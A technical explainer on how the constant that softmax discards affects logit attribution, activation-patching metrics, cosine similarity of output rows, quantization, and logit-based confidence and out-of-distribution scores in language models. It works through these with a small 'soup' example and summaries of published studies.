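In the "too" prompt, suppose an attention head wrote (2, 0) and an MLP wrote (0, 1), which add up to the hidden state (2, 1). Their contributions to the logits of "hot", "salty" and "cold" are:

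| Output matrix | Attention head | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| W | (4, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| W′ | (−2, −4, −6) | (2, 2, 2) |
| W with its average row subtracted | (2, 0, −2) | (0, 0, 0) |

With W, the MLP adds 1 to every logit, so it gets a credit of +1 for the correct token, "hot", although removing it wouldn't change any probability. The result is worse with W′, where the head that produces the entire preference for "hot" gets −2 and the MLP, which has no effect on the probabilities, gets +2.

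Subtracting the average row of W, here (1, 1), from every row solves this. The logits then average zero for any hidden state, and any component that used to raise all logits equally contributes nothing to them.

TransformerLens centred the matrix automatically for years, and older advice is based on that behaviour. But *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced that the library's new way of loading models keeps the original weights unless the user asks for processing. A researcher who moves an old script to the new loader may therefore get different attributions from the same model. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* page recommends turning on processing for both the logit lens and direct logit attribution.

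Centring weights every token equally, so unlikely tokens can distort the credit a component gets. Suppose half the tokens are already extremely unlikely, and a component lowers their logits by 2 without changing the others. The average logit falls by 1, so the component gets a credit of +1 for the correct token, even though that token's probability hardly changes. Subtracting the logit of a plausible alternative instead gives a credit of zero.

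The difference between two logits can also miss relevant effects. If a component raises the logits of "hot" and "salty" by 3 each and leaves "cold" unchanged, the difference between "hot" and "salty" stays the same, even though "cold" becomes much less likely relative to both. Whether to count this effect depends on whether the researcher wants to explain why the model gave one adjective a higher probability than the other, or why both were likely at all.

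A version of this problem came up earlier in research on image classifiers. A common way to explain a classifier's decision is to compute the gradient of the winning class's logit, which measures how much that logit would change if each part of the image changed slightly. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the image to every logit can change this gradient arbitrarily without changing the gradients of the training loss.

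*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with a picture containing a soccer ball and a classifier altered to add the same number to every logit. The number depends strongly on one corner of the classifier's last pooling layer, which summarises regions of the image. The alteration badly distorted heatmaps computed from the logits but didn't change those computed from the probabilities. The experiment shows that a logit heatmap can highlight something with no influence on the classification. Because the alteration was deliberate, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such distortions.

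### Metrics for activation patching

Attribution divides up a sum, whereas activation patching is an experiment on the running model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it in three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
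3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

If the third run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information that matters for the answer. The researcher repeats the third run for each component and needs a number to compare the effects. One common choice is based on the logit difference, LD, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

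effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Each run may add its own constant to the logits, but the constant cancels within each logit difference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 on a task where the model chooses between two names. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 33 times as likely as the other.

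Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare this metric with several others in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They consider the raw logit of the correct answer somewhat unprincipled because its baseline is arbitrary, but they find that it tends to work in practice. Its main weakness is that it can pick out components that raise many logits at once, as the soup MLP illustrates.

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but they respond unevenly to a change in a single logit. Adding 2 to one token's logit raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.76, but from 0.99 only to 0.9986. In the second case the probability is saturated, so a component that raises the logit by a large amount appears to have almost no effect. The log-probability saturates in the same way near its maximum of 0.

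When the correct answer's probability is already near zero, measuring changes in probability can miss components that work against that answer. Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified two attention heads that lower the right name's score. In the corrupted runs, that name's probability averaged only 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than 0.03 on average. A head counted as detected only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, so a negative effect had to be about −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so the probability metric missed it, while the logit difference detected both. When a stronger corruption replaced all the names and cut the probability to 0.0005, the probability metric missed both heads,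 but the logit difference still detected them.

The choice between probability and logit difference can also affect where a calculation seems to take place. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts, and compared the total effect at the last token of the subject's name with the effect at its middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. Someone using probability would conclude that the last token matters far more than the middle ones, but the logit difference results are only weak evidence for that.

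Heimersheim and Nanda warn that logit difference (LD) can also mislead, because it may rise when the wrong answer becomes less likely rather than when the right one becomes more likely. Suppose LD is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that breaks the model, making all tokens equally likely, brings LD to 0 and scores (0 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.5. That looks like half a recovery, even though the patched model's output no longer contains any information about the Eiffel Tower. Checking the log-probability of each answer separately reveals the problem.

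KL divergence from the clean run covers the whole vocabulary, so it reflects changes to tokens that a logit difference ignores. But, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, it also reflects changes unrelated to the task. They recommend computing several metrics, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most when the metrics give different results. That seems right for exploratory work, provided that the two tokens compared are the ones the research question is about.

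### Cosine similarity between tokens' rows

Researchers also compare tokens by the cosine similarity of their rows in the output matrix, which is 1 for rows that point the same way, 0 for rows at right angles and −1 for rows that point in opposite directions. A high value does not necessarily mean that the model treats two tokens alike.

Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, prove that the cosine similarity between two labels' rows doesn't constrain the model's probabilities. For any softmax classifier, including a language model, and any two labels with different rows, there are two other models that give the same probabilities as the original on every input. The cosine similarity between the two rows is 1 in one of these models and −1 in the other.

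The construction adds one shared vector to every row, which is equivalent to moving the origin from which we measure the angles. Two rows lie in opposite directions from the midpoint between them, but in the same direction from a point on the same line beyond either of them. In the soup model, the rows of "hot" and "cold" are (2, 1) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.45. Subtracting their midpoint, (1, 1), from every row gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a similarity of −1. Subtracting (−2, 1) instead gives (4, 0) and (2, 0), with a similarity of 1. The logits for the "too" prompt become (2, 0, −2) after the first subtraction and (8, 6, 4) after the second, but the predictions stay the same.

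Centring removes this freedom, because all matrices that differ by a shared vector have the same centred version. But *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) shows that the probabilities still can't be inferred from the angles between rows. Two tokens whose rows have low similarity can both be likely on the same input, even if all rows have the same length. For example, the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) average to zero and all have length 1. With h = (5, 5), the tokens for (1, 0) and (0, 1) each get a probability of almost 0.5, although their similarity is 0. Conversely, two rows of length 1 that are 10 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.985, but if h has length 50 and points along the difference between them, one token is about 6,000 times as likely as the other.

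Angles also depend on the coordinates of the hidden state. Doubling the first number in every row and halving the first number in h leaves every logit the same but changes the angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this freedom and the shared vector to choose coordinates for studying concepts. Cain (2026) makes the same point about hidden states inside the network, whose cosine similarities can change while the network still computes the same function.

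The differences between rows are more informative, because adding the same vector to every row doesn't change them. Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosine similarities between all these differences, unlike those between the rows themselves, determine which rankings of the labels a softmax model can produce. In the soup model, the differences from "cold" to "salty" and from "salty" to "hot" are both (1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 1. The model can therefore only rank "hot" above "salty" above "cold", rank them in the reverse order, or tie all three, so "salty" can never come first on its own.

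Ordinary cosine similarity is more useful for sigmoid classifiers, which decide separately whether each label applies. In these classifiers, the similarities between the rows determine which combinations of labels are possible. Adding the same vector to every row would change the classifier's decisions, because there is no softmax to cancel the shift.

The theorem means that tokens with similar rows are not guaranteed to be likely in the same contexts, but in a particular trained model they may well tend to be. To show that, a researcher has to look at the hidden states the model produces as well as the angles between the rows.

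### Equivalent matrices after rounding

Adding a shared vector to every row leaves predictions unchanged only if the computer stores the new weights accurately. When developers compress a model, they often store each weight in 4 bits, which allows at most 16 values. In the simplest method, round-to-nearest, each small group of weights within a row shares one step size, set by the largest weight in the group.

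Suppose two tokens have the rows (70, 3) and (70, 1), and each row's rounding step is a seventh of its largest weight, which is 10 for both. Both rows round to (70, 0), which makes the tokens indistinguishable. If we subtract (70, 0) from both rows first, they become (0, 3) and (0, 1). The steps are then 3/7 and 1/7, and rounding leaves both rows unchanged.

Kadav and colleagues tested this on real models by subtracting different multiples of the average row, from −2 to 8, before rounding. They chose the multiple that kept the predictions closest to the original on one set of Wikipedia articles, and then measured the KL divergence from the original predictions on another. With 4-bit round-to-nearest, the results included:

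| Model | No shift | Average row subtracted once | Best multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 1.23 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 1.12 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| XGLM-1.7B | 2.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

For Phi-4-mini the best multiple was 4, a shift that changes nothing at full precision. The shift also helped when the compressed model ran in vLLM. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, fell from 40.57 to 16.28, compared with 11.65 for the uncompressed model. Models that rounding had barely harmed gained little, with the divergence falling from 0.049 to 0.046 for Gemma 3 and from 0.021 to 0.019 for Qwen3.5. On Phi-4-mini, a more careful rounding method, GPTQ, had a lower divergence without any shift (0.158) than round-to-nearest had with the best one. Adding the shift to GPTQ lowered its divergence to 0.059.

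Phi-4-mini also uses its output matrix to turn input tokens into their first hidden states. Softmax doesn't cancel a shift there, so the researchers had to keep the original matrix for the input and store a separate compressed copy for the output.

Two models' predictions can become more similar even as their centred logits move further apart. When Phi-4-mini's weights were rounded, centring them first, which makes them as small as possible overall, gave the smallest total error in the logits. Subtracting four times the average row gave a larger error than no shift, 2.8 times as large in squared terms even after removing the part common to all tokens. The predictions were still closer to the original model's, because the errors fell on different tokens. In a test with another rounding method, the squared error fell from 35 to 13 for tokens with a probability of at least 1%, but rose from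 about 133,000 to 289,000 for tokens below one in a million, which together held only 0.2% of the probability.

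## Reading a model's confidence from probabilities and from logits

People often use a model's probabilities, and sometimes its logits, to judge how far to trust an answer. "Confidence" can mean three things here: how much more probability the model gives one token than the others, how often answers with a given probability are right, and how similar the input is to the training data.

Relative logits fully describe a model's preference between tokens. In the soup example, the logit for "hot" is 2 higher than the logit for "salty", so the model gives "hot" about 7.4 times the probability. Calibration concerns how often such answers are right. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Checking calibration requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

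Familiarity is harder to measure, because a model may spread its probability evenly whether it has learned many good answers or none. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from having several acceptable outcomes, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge. Some argue that raw logits can separate the two where probabilities can't.

### One answer, several wordings

A token's probability can be low even when the model has almost no doubt about the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose the first token has these probabilities:

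| First token | Probability | Answer it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | Paris |
| It | 0.30 | Paris |
| The | 0.25 | Paris |
| Rome | 0.05 | Rome |

The top token has a probability of 0.40, but 95% of the replies name Paris. The entropy is 1.22 over the tokens and 0.20 over the answers. If the four tokens instead named four different cities, their probabilities could be the same, but the model would give its most likely answer only 40% of the time. We can't distinguish these cases using the four logits, even if we know the constant that softmax removes, because the cases differ in what the tokens mean.

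Length causes a similar problem. A sequence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a joint probability of only 0.36. Exponentiating the average log-probability gives 0.95, which corrects for length but not for wording.

### How often confident answers are right

Nakkiran and colleagues avoided the wording problem by measuring confidence in answers instead of tokens. They asked a model each question 50 times at T = 1, with five worked examples in the prompt, and grouped the replies by meaning. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right.

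The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, which have only been trained to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with a billion parameters or fewer.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this calibration through the training loss. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where it was 70% confident, it could reduce its loss by slightly lowering the probability of its top answer on those questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. They assume, without a full proof, that training finds these adjustments when they are easy to learn. For an adjustment to be easy to learn, the model must be able to predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give each answer.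 In a test on Qwen2.5 models, those that could easily learn to predict their own answers also tended to be better calibrated.

Later training can worsen this calibration. Many of the models trained further to follow instructions were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were better calibrated than one also trained on pairs of better and worse replies.

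Step-by-step reasoning can also make a model underconfident or overconfident. On grade-school mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 replies. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on the same problems and overconfident on harder ones.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) suggests that long reasoning might cause overconfidence because the first few tokens commit the model to one line of thought, and each further step makes it less likely to switch to another. Replies may then agree with each other more often without being right more often. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes a related effect of reinforcement learning, which tends to suppress unlikely tokens at points where an argument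 could change direction. The model may do better on a single attempt, but its attempts become less varied, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are right.

### Sorting answers is different from calibration

A badly calibrated score can still help to sort right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure sorting by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. They measure calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports both for a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. On one benchmark, four scores based on token probabilities gave these results:

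| Score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 61.8% | 29.0 points |
| Average token entropy | 58.1% | 24.7 points |
| Maximum token probability | 58.0% | 69.2 points |
| Perplexity | 62.8% | 64.2 points |

Perplexity ranked the answers best but had a calibration error of 64 points. With examples marked right or wrong, we can fit a function that converts such a score into a realistic chance of being right. This can reduce the calibration error, but if the function always rises with the score, it keeps the answers in the same order and so can't improve the AUROC.

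Logits can also be weak evidence of how certain a model is about a single token. *UT-ACA* (2026) tested whether the gap between the top two logits could separate certain from uncertain tokens in the output of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Using the gap alone gave a mean accuracy of 55.5%, close to chance. A detector trained on both logits and hidden states reached 83.4%.

Absolute levels of log-probability are also hard to compare between models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a small reasoning model whose predictions are more spread out than those of related Qwen3 models, although its reasoning is more accurate. A fixed threshold would therefore label the better model as less reliable. The paper instead counts the share of tokens whose log-probability is above the average for the same response. Suppose three chosen tokens have log-probabilities of −0.1,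 −0.2 and −1.5. Lowering all three by 0.5 takes two of them below a threshold of −0.3, but two are still above the new average. (Unlike a common shift of the logits, this change does affect the predictions.)

### Energy and maximum-logit scores

Using the level of the logits as a sign of how familiar an input is was popular in image classification before researchers applied the idea to language models. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed the energy score, which at T = 1 equals −N, the negative of the normaliser. A low energy, and so a high normaliser, is meant to indicate a familiar image.

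In one example, a classifier gave its top class a probability of 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for a house-number image from a different dataset. The normalisers were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11. The top class's log-probability can't show this difference in level because softmax removes it.

A simpler alternative, the maximum-logit score, uses only the largest logit. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) relates the two scores by splitting the normaliser into the largest logit and a remainder that depends only on the differences between logits. In the soup example, N is 5 + 0.143. When one class has nearly all the probability, the remainder is close to zero, so the two scores are almost the same.

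No single score has proved best on every model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared energy, the maximum logit and softmax confidence on three image models, ResNet-50d, MobileNetV3 and Swin Transformer, and their ranking differed on each. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes have high logits whatever the image shows, which makes energy a less reliable sign of familiarity. It subtracts each class's average logit over familiar images before computing the energy. This corrects for fixed differences between classes, but it doesn't remove a shift shared by all the logits that varies from image to image.

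### Logits as evidence in language models

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* that language models need such a score even more than image classifiers do, because several next tokens may be acceptable. When they asked Llama 2 for the name of a president, the most likely first name had a probability of only 0.377, although the model had learned many correct answers.

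Ma and colleagues also imagine two questions that each have the answers a, b and c in the training data. One question appears 3 times and the other 3,000 times. The model might give the three answers the same probabilities in both cases, although it has far more evidence for the frequent question. The researchers believe the size of the logits preserves this difference in evidence.

Their method, LogTokU, takes the K largest logits at a position as amounts of evidence, α₁ to α_K, with a total of α₀. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of probabilities are. The larger the total, the more tightly the distribution clusters around its average. LogTokU then computes two scores:

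AU = −[(α₁/α₀)(ψ(α₁ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)) + … + (α_K/α₀)(ψ(α_K + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1))]

EU = K / [(α₁ + 1) + … + (α_K + 1)]

AU stands for aleatoric uncertainty, and its formula gives the average entropy of the probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution describes. The digamma function, ψ, is close to the logarithm for large numbers. EU stands for epistemic uncertainty, and its formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + the average of the K logits), so high logits always mean low EU. Ma and colleagues interpret high AU as a sign that the model knows several good answers if EU is low, or that it lacks knowledge if EU is also high.

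In one of two tests of LogTokU, models named the emotion in a tweet, and an uncertainty score determined whether they added a second label. A correct addition earned a point, while a wrong one could lose the point already earned. LogTokU did best on all six Llama models, with a normalised score of 86.2% on Llama 2 13B against 74.9% for entropy. The baselines are hard to interpret, though, because the probability baseline added a label when the model was confident, while the entropy baseline added one when it was uncertain.

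The other experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ma and colleagues scored each token's reliability as 1/(AU × EU) and averaged the scores of the least reliable tokens in each answer. They compared the result with probability, entropy and four methods that draw ten replies per question, including semantic entropy, which groups the replies by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.

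With answers graded by an automatic similarity score, LogTokU had the highest AUROC on every model, between 69.7% and 79.8%, and beat the best alternative by 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points. When a language model graded the answers instead, its AUROC fell to between 56.7% and 66.2%. Its lead was at most 4.3 points, and on Llama 2 70B a version of semantic entropy beat it by 0.02 points. On Llama 2 13B, LogTokU's lead over entropy also depended on which tokens were averaged. It was 7.3 points when both methods used the 25 least reliable tokens in an answer, but 0.3 points when both used all of them.

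Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, apply the idea to whole answers. They draw several replies, group them by meaning and average the negative logits of the chosen tokens. On two question sets and two models, the method's AUROC was 2.8 to 5.9 points higher than semantic entropy's. The method is meant for questions where every reply has the same meaning. Semantic entropy is always zero on these questions, so it can't tell right answers from wrong ones and its AUROC is 50%. Semantic Energy's AUROC on them was 58.9% to 66.7%.

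That comparison doesn't show that raw logits are better than log-probabilities. A negative logit is the negative log-probability minus N. *Semantic Energy* assumes a constant normaliser to simplify its derivation. If the normaliser were constant, the average log-probability would rank answers exactly as the average logit does on questions with a single group of replies. Any advantage of raw logits on those questions must therefore come from changes in N, and detecting that advantage requires the average log-probability as a baseline.

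### Using a smaller model's logits

Operators of commercial models rarely disclose raw logits. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, therefore estimate the uncertainty of a closed model with a smaller, open one, which they call a proxy:

1. They collect ten replies from the closed model to each of 100 prompts, half of them from the evaluation tasks and half from general conversations.
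2. They train a proxy, usually Llama 3 3B, to imitate the replies, while a second network tries to tell the imitations from the originals.
3. They feed each new question and the closed model's answer to the proxy, and compute AU and EU from the proxy's logits for that answer.

With GPT-4 as the closed model, the average AUROC over three question sets was 73.2%. This was about 11 percentage points higher than the best baseline, a relative improvement of 18.2%. Unlike the baselines, the trained proxy needs only one reply from the closed model.

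But most of this success doesn't depend on the imitation. On TruthfulQA with GPT-4's answers, training raised the proxy's AUROC from 77.8% to 80.8%. With Llama 2 70B and Qwen3-32B as targets, it added 2.1 and 2.5 points. In all three cases, the untrained proxy provided about nine tenths of the trained proxy's improvement over chance. The score therefore seems to measure mainly how plausible an answer is under a second model. That can be useful, but it isn't a direct measurement of the closed model's knowledge.

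The proxy can't learn the closed model's missing constants either, because adding the same constant to all of the closed model's logits doesn't affect its replies. The level of the proxy's logits comes from its own weights and training.

The results on open models were mixed. For Llama 2 70B on TruthfulQA, the proxy's AUROC was 80.2%, compared with 72.2% for LogTokU applied to the model's own logits. For Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, AUROC was higher with the model's own logits (75.2%) than with the proxy (69.4%).

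### Identical predictions with different evidence

These scores depend on the constant that softmax removes. With the soup logits of (5, 3, 1), EU is 3/(6 + 4 + 2), or 0.25. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the entropy of the model's probabilities, but it lowers EU to 3/(16 + 14 + 12), or 0.071. AU rises from 0.84 to 1.07, close to its maximum of 1.10 for three tokens, and the reliability 1/(AU × EU) rises from 4.8 to 13.1.

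AU changes because LogTokU uses the logits as evidence without exponentiating them. The average probabilities of its Dirichlet distribution are 0.556, 0.333 and 0.111 before the shift and 0.385, 0.333 and 0.282 after it. The model's softmax probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 in both cases.

Adding 10 to every logit at every position would leave the order of the EU scores unchanged. But the shift can also differ between inputs, as it does when we add the same vector to every row of the output matrix. The matrices W and W′ from the earlier soup example give identical predictions, but the prompt that seems more familiar under W seems less familiar under W′. In the table, negative logits count as no evidence.

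| Measurement | "too" prompt | "fridge" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy with W or W′ | 0.441 | 0.832 |
| EU with W | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| EU with W′ | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Normaliser with W | 5.14 | 2.41 |
| Normaliser with W′ | 0.14 | 7.41 |

Both EU and the energy score suggest that the "too" prompt is the more familiar one with W and the less familiar one with W′, so neither score can be a function of the model's predictions alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, notes the same problem for energy in classifiers of network data and describes a method that limits how much the sum of the logits varies during training.

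Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits of (20, 18) and (30, 28) give the same probabilities, but argue that training still constrains the overall level of the logits. They split the cross-entropy loss into two parts. One resembles the loss used in evidential learning, which trains networks to output amounts of evidence, and the other acts as a penalty on the logits. However, adding 10 to both logits changes the two parts by equal and opposite amounts, so the total loss doesn't favour either level. If the token with the higher logit is correct, the evidential part rises from 0.644 to 0.660, the penalty falls from −0.517 to −0.533, and the total stays at 0.127.

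They also offer a proof that training increases the sum of the K largest logits. The proof assumes that gradient descent can adjust each logit directly, and shows that the sum can't fall if the correct token's logit is among the K largest.

As in the earlier soup example, however, such a step leaves the average logit over the vocabulary unchanged. The top logits rise only relative to the rest, and the full set of probabilities preserves that change. If the questions seen 3 and 3,000 times started with the same average logit and ended with the same probabilities for every token, this calculation would give them the same logits. To explain a difference in average logit, we need to look at how real networks are trained.

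### What might give the level a stable meaning

A score that depends on the constant could still be useful within one model. Although the shared vector in W′ was arbitrary, a trained model has one particular output matrix, and several parts of its training may influence the level of its logits.

**Initialisation and the optimiser.** The average logit at any position equals the average row of W multiplied by h. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that the loss gradients for all the rows add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average row at its initial value. Adam, which most language model developers use, scales each row's update separately and makes relatively larger updates for rare tokens, so the average row moves.

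In the smaller experiments, the average of the rows was 63% to 82% as long as a typical row with ordinary Adam, but only 1% to 3% as long with a version that scaled all the rows equally. The level of a model's logits thus partly reflects token frequencies and the choice of optimiser. It could still be related to familiarity, because the average logit also depends on h, but the calculation doesn't show that it is.

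*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) found that some classifiers have an average logit near zero without special treatment, so centring the logits would have made little difference in its experiments.

**Weight decay** shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Among output matrices that differ only by a vector added to every token's output vector, it favours the centred one, which has the smallest sum of squares. The effect may be weak. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, found that the average logit still drifted far from zero at high learning rates.

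Soft-capping makes the predictions depend on the average logit before the cap, so the training loss can influence that average. Most models also normalise the final hidden state h before multiplying it by the output matrix, which limits how far the average logit can vary between inputs.

**A penalty on the normaliser.** Very large logits can make training unstable because of rounding errors. To prevent this, some developers add a z-loss to the ordinary loss:

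total loss = cross-entropy + λN²

With the common setting λ = 0.0001, the penalty for the soup logits is about 0.0026. The penalty pushes N towards zero. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the penalty but not the cross-entropy.

Stollenwerk and colleagues compared these methods on models with 16 to 221 million parameters. In the models with no special treatment, the average logit diverged at high learning rates. In models trained with z-loss, it was better controlled and negative. This fits the formula, because when N is zero, the logits are log-probabilities, and their average over the 50,304-token vocabulary can't be higher than −10.8.

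*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) proposes centring the output matrix W after every training step, which keeps the average logit at zero. The paper notes that, unlike z-loss, this changes the matrix directly and adds nothing to the loss. It doesn't affect the gradients either. So if a model has separate input and output matrices, training it with and without this step should produce two models that make the same predictions, apart from rounding, but have different raw logits. The identifiability problem can therefore arise from an ordinary choice of training method.

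These methods can give the level a stable meaning, but they may also remove the extra information it was supposed to provide. If a z-loss made N zero everywhere, raw logits would equal log-probabilities and the energy score would be the same for every input. If the average logit were always zero, anyone with the complete probabilities could compute the logits and N exactly. Raw logits add something to complete probabilities only if their level varies between inputs in a way that the probabilities don't determine, and that variation is related to familiarity.

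### An experiment to test the claim

Such an experiment could add made-up facts to a training set, some 3 times and others 3,000 times, while keeping the mix of answers the same. After training, researchers would do the following:

1. Predict each fact's frequency, and whether the model's answer is right, from measurements that a common shift can't change. These would include entropy, the gaps between the top logits, and the centred logits.
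2. Add the normaliser to the prediction, and check whether it improves results on facts that weren't used to fit it.
3. Repeat the training with other random starting weights and optimisers, and with and without weight decay and z-loss.

An improvement in the second step would show that the level carries extra information in that model. If the other training runs showed the same improvement and the same relationship between level and frequency, that would support the broader claim that evidence accumulates in the logits. If the direction of that relationship changed between runs, each model would need its own calibration.

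Researchers can also run an easier test on existing models by centring the logits, recomputing a score such as LogTokU and comparing its AUROC with the original. If the centred version does as well, the logits' overall level wasn't responsible for the score's success. Comparing LogTokU with entropy can't show this, because the two differ in their formulas as well as in whether they use that level.

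### Softmax as an evidential classifier

In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) use the exponentials of the logits, instead of the logits themselves, as the evidence αᵢ. The average probabilities of the resulting Dirichlet distribution are then exactly the softmax probabilities. They use this to prove that every softmax classifier is a "simplified evidential classifier", meaning one that turns logits into positive amounts of evidence and uses only their proportions for prediction and training.

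A simpler loss, computed from the average probabilities alone, provably approaches the usual evidential loss as the total evidence grows. In a test on recognising spoken commands, models trained with the simpler losses performed about as well as those trained with the original method, in accuracy and in deciding when to withhold a prediction.

This doesn't prove that the total evidence measures knowledge. In the soup example, the total is 171.22, and dividing the number of tokens by it gives an uncertainty of 0.018. Adding 10 to every logit reduces the uncertainty to less than one in a million but leaves the proportions unchanged, so a loss that depends only on the proportions is the same in both cases. Hayta and colleagues say that the ratio of tokens to total evidence lacks its usual evidential interpretation when no fixed amount is added to the evidence, as with softmax.

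Evidential learning in general has the same difficulty. According to Hayta and colleagues, earlier work showed that its uncertainty doesn't necessarily disappear with unlimited training data and depends heavily on its settings. Other work found that the method can still detect unfamiliar inputs well, so a score may be useful in practice even if it doesn't strictly measure a lack of knowledge.

### Choosing a confidence measure

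The right measure depends on what the interface returns and what the user wants to know. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey, covers methods for several levels of access. In one of them, P(True), the user asks the model whether its answer is correct and reads the probability of the token "True". The survey also covers a method that uses how often each answer appears in repeated samples, which requires no logits.

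| Access | How strongly the model prefers an answer | How likely the answer is to be right | Whether the input is familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Share of repeated replies with the same meaning | The same share, calibrated on marked examples | A proxy model, tested on known familiar and unfamiliar inputs |
| Top-K log-probabilities | Gaps between the listed tokens, if each token is a complete answer | P(True) or average log-probability, calibrated | The same as for text only |
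| Complete probabilities | All gaps, and entropy | The same as for top-K, with entropy as another candidate | Centred logits, tested in the same way |
| Raw logits | The same as for complete probabilities | The same, plus the normaliser if it improves results on new examples | The normaliser or energy, if it beats centred logits |
| Hidden states | The same as for raw logits | A detector trained on marked examples | A detector trained on familiar and unfamiliar inputs |

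To choose and check a measure:

1. **Decide what counts as an answer.** If several wordings are possible, group the replies by meaning before computing confidence.
2. **Start with a measure that ignores the common shift.** Use raw logits only if they improve on it in a fair comparison.
3. **Collect marked examples from the intended task.** Use some to fit the conversion from score to chance of success, and keep the rest for testing.
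4. **Check both calibration and sorting.** Calibration matters more if someone will act on the stated percentage, and AUROC matters more if the aim is to send the most doubtful answers to a person.
5. **Repeat the test after any change** to the model, its temperature, the length of its reasoning or the kind of question.

*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents build insurance risk models. The system converts each agent's average log-probability into an estimated chance of success, then combines these estimates into a score for the whole workflow.

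When the researchers deliberately corrupted the insurance data, these scores hardly changed. With Llama 2 7B, the average was 0.7345 on the original data and 0.7342 on the corrupted data, although the agents detected the errors in only 45% of cases. With Qwen2.5 7B, the agents detected 90% of the errors, but the average score on the corrupted data was only 0.583. Anyone choosing between the two models by confidence would have picked Llama 2 7B, which missed more errors.

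## Reconstructing the distribution from a restricted interface

Most interfaces return much less than a complete probability vector. A top-K output alone does not determine the whole distribution. If users can also add a bias to chosen tokens' logits, repeated queries can recover the relative logits of the whole vocabulary, even from text alone. Without a bias setting, someone who sees only text has to estimate probabilities by counting how often each token appears, which works well only for likely tokens.

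### What a top-K output leaves open

An interface to a model with a five-token vocabulary might show only the top two logits, 2 and 1. The three hidden logits can have any value up to 1, since a token with a higher logit would have been shown instead. If all three are extremely low, the two listed tokens have probabilities of about 0.731 and 0.269. If all three equal 1, the top token has a probability of 0.405 and the other four have 0.149 each. Many other distributions also fit these two logits.

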